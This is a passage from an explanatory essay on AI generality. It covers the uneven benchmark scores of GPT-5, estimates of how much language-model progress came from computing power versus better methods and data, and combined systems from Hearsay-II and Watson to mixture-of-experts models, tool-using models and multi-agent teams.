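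- "The capital of Denmark is" requires a fact.
- "17 + 25 =" requires arithmetic, unless that very sum appeared in training.
- An English sentence followed by the first half of its French translation requires some ability to translate.
- The last page of a detective story, just before the name of the murderer, may require following the plot.
- A half-finished computer program requires some idea of what the programmer was trying to do.

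A model with more of these skills makes fewer errors, so the one objective rewards all of them. No one has to list the skills or write a separate error formula for each. AlphaZero's formula was not specific to any subject either, but training on chess games could teach it only chess.

A model can reach low error without acquiring a skill in the way a person would. It may have memorised the answer or picked up a cue that usually works. For example, a name that appears often near the end of a story might be a good guess for the murderer whatever the plot. Training rewards whatever predicts the text, so researchers have to test the model on new examples to find out what it has learned.

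### The prompt in place of the program

The text a user gives the model is called the prompt, and it determines which job the model does. With the same weights, the model will summarise an article if the prompt includes the instruction "summarise this" and translate it if the instruction is "translate this into French".

This resembles Turing's universal machine, which takes its job from the text on its tape. But the universal machine carries out its instructions exactly, while a language model follows them only as well as its training allows. The universal machine also needs the complete procedure, whereas a language model often needs only a description of the result. Someone can ask a language model to translate a letter without knowing how to translate, but a spreadsheet user has to supply the formulas.

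OpenAI gave the first well-known demonstration in 2019 with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and had learned from about eight million web pages. When researchers added "TL;DR:" (an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary) to the end of a news article, GPT-2 continued with something like a summary, though no one had trained it to summarise. The summaries were poor, scoring barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, but they scored even worse without the cue, so those few characters had changed the model's task.

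GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights. It could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French equivalents, with no change to its weights. It was one program with many uses, but some of its skills were still narrow. A child who has learned to carry digits can add both two-digit and five-digit numbers. In OpenAI's tests, after seeing some solved sums, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time but got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right.

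By late 2025, developers were testing a single model on very different kinds of work. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses 17 tests on which Google had compared its Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an older Gemini. The tests cover graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, reading charts, learning from videos, working in a computer terminal and physical common sense in over 100 languages, among other tasks. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel placed today's chatbots between the usual categories. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls these models "savant systems" because they are far broader than a chess program but combine superhuman skills with failures at things most adults find easy.

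That is enough to refute the claim that any single application must be narrow. "Continue this text" is one application, but it turned out to include translation, programming and much else. What remains open is whether the range can extend to most of what people do, including tasks unlike anything in the training data. (How much of the progress since GPT-2 came from larger training runs is a separate question, for the next section.)

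### How uneven the abilities are

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 in October 2025 on ten broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. A score of 100 means the level of a well-educated adult. Fourati reproduces the results, nine of which are:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
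| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

Working memory, the tenth, also improved. Seven abilities rose together, several of them steeply, but three did not change, although we would expect a better model to be better at everything if its ability were a single quantity. The zero for storing memories probably reflects how companies deploy these models more than what the models have learned. A model's weights do not change while people use it, so what it picks up in one conversation is gone in the next unless other software saves it.

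GPT-5's overall reasoning score obscures a more relevant gap, its zero for adapting. It got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people think, and half marks for induction. Adapting counts for only a tenth of the score, but it is close to what Chollet means by intelligence and to what an unfamiliar task requires.

Hendrycks and colleagues took a plain average of the ten abilities, which gave 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. Fourati objects that an average lets a strength make up for any weakness. He replaces it with a family of averages,

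M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where the s are the scores and p determines how far strengths can compensate. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. A system that scores 50 and 50 on two abilities gets 50 at every p. One that scores 90 and 10 also gets 50 at p = 1, but it gets 30 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It cuts GPT-5 from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

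Most of the drop comes from GPT-5's zero for storing memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If the replacement were 1%, the same scores would give about 39%. Fourati also considers a model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 for storing memories, and reports that its coherence score is much higher. Calculated from the published scores, the plain average rises by only 3 points, but the coherence score rises from 24% to about 55%. The 24% is therefore better evidence of one severe gap than of general weakness.

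Fourati finds support in other tests. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles. Those scores are closer to 24% than to 58%, but this is weak support because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by accident, and the makers of a test decide how hard it is.

His case for balance relies more on evidence about people. Those who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and psychologists usually take this as a sign that the abilities share something. A similar correlation between AI models' scores on different benchmarks would prove much less than it seems to. Suppose a company sells a chess program and a translation program as a bundle and improves both every year. Across five yearly versions, the two scores rise together, although the programs share nothing. AI models also improve from year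 to year, so their scores could rise together for the same reason. It would be more informative to train a model further on one skill and see whether unrelated skills change.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about single scores extend to formulas like Fourati's, which give a low total to a system that is bad enough at something important. GPT-5's results support those doubts, since its score is 58%, 16% or close to 0% depending on the formula's parameter p. Fourati partly agrees, writing that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and that any score depends on which tests go into it.

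They call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. Their main example is that changes to an image too small for people to see can fool an image classifier. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although critics often take these errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats those as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

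From this they conclude that neither a bizarre failure at one task nor a high score on one type of test is enough to tell whether a system has general intelligence. For example, language models can beat the human average on IQ tests. Such scores may go along with wider abilities in people, but nobody has shown that they do in machines.

The rule is sound for single tasks, but defenders of a model could turn it into an excuse by applying it to every failure. A long list of failures in ordinary work is evidence of narrowness, even if the intelligence behind them is strange. The GPT-5 scores show that one program can be both very broad and very uneven, but that model dates from August 2025, so its scores don't measure how large the gaps are in the models of late 2026.

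### What would settle the point

A decisive test would have to keep the program fixed and change the tasks. Researchers would take one model, freeze its weights and rule out specialised components, so that any breadth came from the model itself. They would then draw tasks at random from a long list of what people do at work and at home, including tasks invented after the model's training ended. The model would get the same instructions and the same chance to practise as a competent person who was new to the task. New tasks are essential because a company can train a model on any benchmark it knows about, and Chollet's lookup table shows that a system could score well that way without becoming a better learner.

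The result should be a list of passes and failures, not an average. If the model passed all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, it would probably fail less than 1% of the full task list, since a model that fails 1% of tasks would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rightly say that people chose what goes on the task list, but that matters less here because the strong conclusion is about what people can do.

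A pass on that scale would refute the strong conclusion for single programs. The opposite result would take longer to establish, because one model's failure is only weak evidence that the next will fail. The narrow-tool position would gain real support if several generations of models, each trained far more than the last, kept improving at familiar kinds of task while their pass rate on new kinds stayed flat.

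## How much of AI progress came from computing power

Language models improved a great deal between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5 in 2025. Over those years companies trained them with far more computing power, but also changed their methods and data. Researchers disagree widely about how much each contributed. Estimates of the yearly reduction in computing power needed for a given result, thanks to better methods and data, range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold.

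### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the best-known one, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average error per token when the model predicts text, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants. Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D. For GPT-3, which trained on about 300 billion tokens, that gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

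If developers divide the compute well between weights and data, the law simplifies to

L = E + a / C^γ.

More compute keeps reducing the reducible error (L − E), but the exponent γ is small, so large reductions require multiplying compute many times over. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern network, while the DeepMind researchers had found 0.154 with other data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. At 0.093, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. At 0.154, ten times the compute cuts it by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

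The law predicts a model's average error on text, but not which abilities the model will have. Suppose arithmetic matters for one token in a thousand, and a larger model raises the probability of the right digit from 0.1 to 0.9. That large improvement in arithmetic lowers average error by only 0.002. Long tasks can also hide gradual progress. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

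### Swapping the machine and the program

With ordinary software, a simple way to separate the effect of better hardware from that of better methods is to run a new program on an old computer and an old program on a new one. Chess suits this test because players and programs have Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means the stronger side should score about ten points for every one its opponent scores.

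*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, at 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions. With the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a PC processor from 1997, it would still reach about 3,000. The author estimates that it would drop to Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, available in 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, when an ordinary PC would have been fast enough with a better program. *Measuring hardware overhang* equates the improvement in chess methods to a hundredfold increase in computing power, or about ten years.

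Ratings for old programs on new machines are harder to find. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* checked a list of blitz ratings, led by Stockfish 14 at 3,745 Elo, and found no old program that the testers had run on a modern machine. Fritz 5.32, from 1997, was listed only with old hardware.

Ho and colleagues describe a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so better machines and better methods had contributed about equally over those 20 years.

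Robotics is a rare case of research continuing while computing power stood still. Moravec (2000) writes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that the computers available to research robots stayed at about one MIPS for decades, because laboratories used falling prices to buy smaller machines instead of faster ones. In 1980 a robot cart at Stanford took five hours to cover 30 metres. After 1990 power rose to 10, 100 and then 1,000 MIPS, and robots began to map and navigate unfamiliar offices. This is good evidence that slow machines had held robots back. But methods mattered too, since in 1992 Moravec's own laboratory found tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps by a factor of a hundred.

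Better software makes up for weak hardware less well when the software is a neural network. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that chess programs with neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than classical ones do. A modern language model would not fit in the memory of a computer from 1999.

### The same result with less compute

For neural networks, researchers usually fix a level of performance and measure how the training compute needed to reach it falls over time. A new method that reaches the same level with a third of the compute triples effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

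Estimates of how much progress came from better methods depend on the performance level researchers choose as a target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes methods look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, methods seem to explain nearly everything, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it. Hernandez and Brown similarly argue that for abilities no earlier system had, any estimate of the compute saved by better methods would be astronomical and not very meaningful.

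Ho and colleagues' 2024 study avoids a single target by fitting a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It treats each weight and each token of data as worth more every year, so that

N_eff = N × exp(rate × years),

and likewise for D, and it finds the rates that best fit the models' errors. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. The 95% range is 5 to 14 months, or 1.8-fold to 5-fold a year. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend makes methods worth a factor of 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

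Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the credit for lower error between compute and methods. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose more compute alone would cut the error by 6 points, better methods alone by 2, and both together by 10. Methods add 2 points if they come first and 4 if they come second, so their share is the average, 3, and compute's is the remaining 7. For pairs of real models, the researchers attribute 60–95% of the improvement to compute and the rest to methods.

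Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges weaknesses in this estimate, which the article's author helped produce. The model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given moment, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of growth could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

Later estimates include training on top of basic text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

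score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then assume that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168, because within each family the recipe stayed the same while the compute changed. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is worth exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times the compute each year.

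The estimate ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, mostly because k is uncertain. k is 0.20 for LLaMA 2 but 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and because k divides the exponent, switching from the first value to the second raises the central estimate from 4-fold to 20-fold a year. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so a contribution of 0.297 units a year from methods would be slightly more than half of the gain. The 2024 study attributed less than half to methods, but it covered earlier years, measured error on text and left out later stages of training.

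The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute used to reach that score. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

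Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which DistilBERT depended on. In the comments on the full post, a critic pointed out that the lines for different scores give rates from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. He suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. The author removed both and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median, which answers that suspicion but doesn't address the wide range of rates.

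### Gains that grow with the machine

In all these estimates, a better method multiplies the effect of computing power by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training networks themselves. They compared the LSTM, a standard network for text before 2017, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also removed later improvements from the Transformer to measure how much each one helped.

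Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined 21.7-fold reduction relative to the LSTM, but the measured reduction was only 7.9-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer gave a larger reduction, which grew when the target was harder. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest target and a 29th to reach a harder one.

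Such a gap can grow without any new invention. Suppose the old method's reducible error falls as 1 / C^0.08 and the new method's as 1 / C^0.10, where C is compute as a multiple of the level at which the two perform equally. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.25, so the new method saves a factor of C^0.25, which is 10-fold at C = 10,000 and 100-fold at C = 100 million. Anyone who measured progress against the old method would see steady improvement even though developers had only bought more compute.

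Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 budget on the trend for notable models, and estimate that better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which calls for more data and fewer weights for a given amount of compute, accounts for another 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a small developer using 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have saved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from faster hardware over ten years under Moore's law.

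*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact, and that core methods other than the Transformer have improved less than 10-fold since 2018. That may go too far. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the larger figures depend on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that better settings might have helped the LSTM. Still, a constant 10-fold gain every year from new algorithms is hard to believe. Epoch AI notes that it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and does not look that different in design.

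### How much of the method is data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, suggests that much of the missing improvement came from better training text. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text across years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved the models as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times.

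The two factors multiply to 44, but Patel and Han's combined yearly figure of 1.57-fold comes to about 15-fold over six years. The gains therefore overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Patel and Han warn that small models gain more from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to waste. They think newer recipes were valuable mainly for keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, which a small experiment cannot show.

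OpenAI's original training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a guess at how four factors multiplied to produce this drop: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the machine and 8-fold from better data.

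The main estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | What it measures | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error on text, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold (1.8 to 5) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores at the frontier | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier scores, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error on text, extrapolated from small runs | about 2.1-fold |
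| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models | about 1.6-fold |

The Epoch AI author guesses that the rate is 10-fold a year when all training is included, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. The figures in the table conflict less than they appear to, because the lower ones come from small experiments that leave out later stages of training, and the highest includes copying from stronger models.

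### Two jumps that more training compute does not explain

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. On the 2025 capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. With k = 0.168, the 0.56 gap corresponds to about a 28-fold increase in training compute, and the LLaMA families' different values of k give increases from 16-fold to over 100-fold. GPT-5's higher score must have come from something other than a larger training run.

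Much of the gain probably came from reasoning training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers after it has written out a long chain of intermediate steps. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If this is right, capability rose from 1.77 to 2.65 without a new base model. SemiAnalysis credits computing power, because OpenAI was increasing the compute it used for reinforcement learning. So GPT-5 is evidence against measuring progress by the size of the whole training run, but weaker evidence that computing power did not matter.

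The second jump is on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Because scores follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, such a rise looks more sudden than the change in capability behind it. But normal growth in training compute would not have been enough to produce it. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, or 6.6-fold over those 16 months. By the 2025 formula, that adds about 0.32 units of capability, less than half of the 0.73 that the frontier usually gains in that time. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

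Reasoning training explains part of the rise. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much from it as they would have from ten times the training compute. But o3 was already a reasoning model, so introducing the technique cannot explain how later models overtook o3. They would have needed more of this training, better use of it or stronger base models. Some of the gain may also come from practice, since developers can train models on puzzles of the same kind.

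The computing power used while a model answers also contributes. A reasoning model with fixed weights can write more tokens before it answers, try several approaches and check them. On hard mathematics problems, scores tend to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal improvement takes several times as much computing. Chess search shows the same pattern, but a reasoning model can search for answers to many kinds of question. A faster machine lets the same model generate more tokens before a deadline, and so solve some problems it would otherwise have failed. Without Astra's scores at several fixed token budgets, it is unclear how much of its 95.0% came from longer reasoning.

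### Ranking brains and networks by compute

People who credit most AI progress to computing power can compare AI systems with animals and people. Ranking them all by training compute gives an order that most people would find reasonable. For a brain, the equivalent of training compute is the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. One set of rough estimates gives 10¹⁷ operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a person. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ and GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³.

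This is evidence that computing power matters, but it is coarse. The list covers eight orders of magnitude, so a method that saves a factor of 100 moves a system by only a quarter of the list's length. The ranking can so hold across the whole list but fail for neighbours such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. People also have to decide how to compare a bee with an image classifier, and the estimates for brains could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The mining network of the digital currency Ethereum, at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, would rank far above the human brain, although it learned nothing. Supporters avoid this problem by ranking only systems with flexible and efficient learning methods, and so concede that computing power needs the right program.

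### Why the credit is hard to divide

Many methods came out of experiments that needed a lot of computing power. Finding the Chinchilla rule required a series of expensive training runs, and the rule made little difference until models were very large. Reasoning training would probably have done little for GPT-2. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reinforce, and Millidge argues that it began to work because better data had made models good enough to produce them.

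A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever new methods would never have appeared if the price of computing had stayed the same, because researchers would have run fewer experiments and spent their time on hand-made tweaks of no lasting value, the kind of work Sutton criticizes in "The Bitter Lesson". Running an old program on a new machine cannot test this claim, because it shows how well the finished methods work but not how much computing it took to find them.

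Computing power also influences methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual model, in which capability is A × T (methods times training compute), with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T. In the usual model, methods that are ten times better always multiply capability by ten. In the alternative, once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until developers have enough compute to use them. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods suited to small machines, and nobody knows how well those methods would have worked.

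A larger version of Patel and Han's grid would settle part of this. Researchers would train old and new recipes on old and new data, at budgets from 10¹⁸ to at least 10²² FLOP, and tune each recipe at every size. They would add reasoning training to some of the models and test all of them with the same limits on answering time. The most informative runs would be those that companies have no reason to pay for, such as training an LSTM on a modern budget. If new methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every size, Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is wrong. If the reduction keeps growing with size, much of the progress that seems to come from a series of new methods comes from using a few old ones with more compute.

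The grid would still not show where new methods come from. To find out, someone would have to give similar research teams the same problem and very different amounts of computing power for a year or two, then compare their best methods at the same scale. If the teams with little computing power found equally good methods, the case for crediting methods separately from computing power would be much stronger.

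## What happens when specialised components are combined

Engineers have combined specialised programs into larger systems since the 1970s. The early systems worked but stayed narrow. Recent ones are far broader, but nearly all contain a general language model, so it is hard to tell how much of the breadth comes from combining the parts.

### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency began a five-year programme to build machines that understand connected speech. One result was Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, which answered spoken questions about a collection of computer-science papers and had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It had about a dozen components, each with one kind of knowledge. One cut the sound into segments, another estimated which syllables the segments formed, and others dealt with words or grammar.

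The components never called each other directly. They all read from and wrote on a shared store, the blackboard, which had separate levels for segments, syllables, words and phrases. Each entry was a guess about one stretch of the recording, with a rating of its credibility. Suppose someone has said "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" and a component has just written "Feldman" as its guess for the last word. One cycle then runs like this:

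1. A monitor checks which components the new entry concerns. Each component has a trigger condition, and the grammar component's condition is a credible new word or phrase.
2. The triggered components put proposed actions in a queue. The grammar component proposes to work out which words could come before "Feldman".
3. A scheduler rates every proposal in the queue, largely by how credible the underlying guesses are and how much progress the action promises, and runs the best one.
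4. That action writes new guesses on the blackboard, such as "and" just before "Feldman". Another component can then compare them with the sound, and the next cycle begins.

No component handled the whole task, and the scheduler only had to compare ratings. So narrow parts can coordinate on a single task without a general program directing them. But people had designed the levels, trigger conditions and ratings for speech. Engineers who reused the design for other problems, such as interpreting sonar signals, had to write new components.

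Hearsay-II understood about 90% of its test sentences, while Harpy, a rival system from the same university, understood about 95%. Harpy combined the sounds, words and grammar into one large network before processing any speech, then searched that network for the best path. Hearsay-II kept its knowledge in separate components, which made it easier to change but not better at the task.

### Watson's weighted evidence

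IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. It combined more than a hundred techniques for analysing clues, finding possible answers and judging the evidence for them. For each clue, it collected a few hundred candidate answers, and dozens of scoring programs rated each one. One program might check whether the candidate was the right type of thing, such as a city, and another how well the clue matched a passage that mentioned the candidate.

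Nobody had to decide by hand how much to trust each program. IBM ran Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers and fitted weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, so that right answers got high confidence and wrong ones got low confidence. In its simplest form, the formula is

confidence = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ),

where each x is one program's score, each w is its weight, b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two programs, with weights 3 and 2, and b is −4. A candidate with scores of 1 and 0.5 gets σ(0), or 50%. One with scores of 0 and 1 gets σ(−2), or 12%. IBM fitted separate weights for different kinds of clue, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if its best candidate's confidence was high enough.

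Learned weights provide some of the rules Tooby called for about when each program helps. Computing power also mattered. An early version of Watson took about two hours per clue on one processor, and about three seconds once the work was spread over 2,880 cores.

IBM then applied Watson to medicine. Each quiz clue had come with one agreed answer, but there was no comparable stock of cancer cases with agreed treatments, and hospital records are full of abbreviations and gaps. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project that it never used to treat patients, according to a university audit that became public in 2017. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology. Its training had relied on a small number of cases that doctors made up. In 2022 IBM agreed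 to sell much of its health business.

Poor management and inflated marketing probably explain some of this, so it is not a clean test of the design. But it fits the narrow-tool position quite well. A system that combined a hundred techniques could still only answer quiz questions until people supplied new components, data and weights.

### Experts that share one training run

Many of today's language models use a design called mixture of experts. Despite the name, these models do not work like a panel of specialists in law, biology and so on, with each question going to the right one.

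A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through dozens of layers. In an ordinary model, every token goes through the same large block of weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with several smaller ones, the "experts", and adds a small router. For one token in one layer, it does the following:

1. The router multiplies the token's numbers by its own weights to get a score for each expert.
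2. It keeps the highest few scores, often two or eight, and ignores the other experts.
3. It turns those scores into shares that add up to 1. If the top two scores are 2 and 1, the shares are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the shares.

Each layer has its own router and experts, so no single expert handles even one word. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, so each token needs only about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion weights. This design is meant to store more in the model without doing more arithmetic per token.

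Gradient descent trains the experts and the routers together, on the same text and with the same error. No one assigns a subject to an expert. Choosing an expert is all-or-nothing, though, which gives training little information about the experts that the router leaves out. One remedy is to add random noise to the scores, so that other experts sometimes get a turn. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, presents this as a way to make discrete routing trainable. Developers also add a penalty for uneven use, commonly

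N × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts in equal use, the penalty is 1. If everything goes to one expert, it is 4.

Experts specialise by subject more clearly in some models than in others. Mistral's researchers found no obvious pattern in which experts Mixtral used for different topics. Its routers treated biology and philosophy texts much alike and responded more to features such as the indentation of computer code. The developers of OLMoE, a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, found clearer specialisation in areas such as code and scientific papers. In January 2025, Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba offered a likely reason for such differences. Developers often calculate the penalty for uneven use of experts over a small batch of text. If the batch is all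 code, the penalty pushes code towards every expert equally, so none can specialise in it. When Qiu and colleagues calculated it over a much larger mixture of texts, the experts specialised more and the models improved.

So experts can specialise somewhat, but they develop inside one general model and are useless outside it. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in July 2025, comes closer to joining separate parts. Organisations train their own experts on private data, and developers merge them afterwards. The merged model clearly beat the public model it was built from. But every expert had also started from that public model, which was already general, so FlexOlmo doesn't show that narrow parts can become general together.

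### A language model with tools

The most common combination today is a language model that can call other programs. The model itself only writes text. The harness (the software around it) tells it which tools exist and then goes through a short loop:

1. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a calculator and the sum 48,317 × 2,906.
2. The harness recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the calculator.
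3. It adds the result, 140,409,202, to the text in front of the model.
4. The model continues from there, either by calling another tool or by answering.

Giving a language model tools compensates for weaknesses that more training fixes slowly. GPT-3 failed at most five-digit additions, but a calculator from the 1970s gets them all right. A search engine supplies facts from after the model's training ended. Both tools remain narrow. The model uses a general grasp of language, which the calculator lacks, to identify "how much would 2,906 of these cost?" as a multiplication problem.

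The ability to run code differs from other tools because a programming language is universal in Turing's sense. If no suitable component exists, the model can write one, as Drexler wanted his services to do. The everyday narrow-tool argument assumes that a person has to write each new application. With a model that writes code, the person only has to describe the problem, though the model may still write a bad program.

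Text also solves Tooby's problem of common formats. Hearsay-II needed hand-designed levels on its blackboard, but tools and models can now exchange ordinary sentences, tables and code.

### One agent or several

Developers often combine several agents, which are language models that work towards a goal in repeated steps, usually with tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes one such design, Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs separate agents for web browsing, files, coding and the terminal.

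Teams of specialised agents often fail. Cemri and Pan (2025) examined 1,642 execution records from seven multi-agent frameworks and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: badly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Adding checks helped. But the study didn't compare the teams with single agents on the same tasks, so it doesn't show that single agents would have done better.

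Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, either alone or in one of four kinds of team:

- **Independent** agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together.
- **Centralised** teams have an orchestrator that hands out work and checks it.
- **Decentralised** teams have no leader, and the agents debate until they agree.
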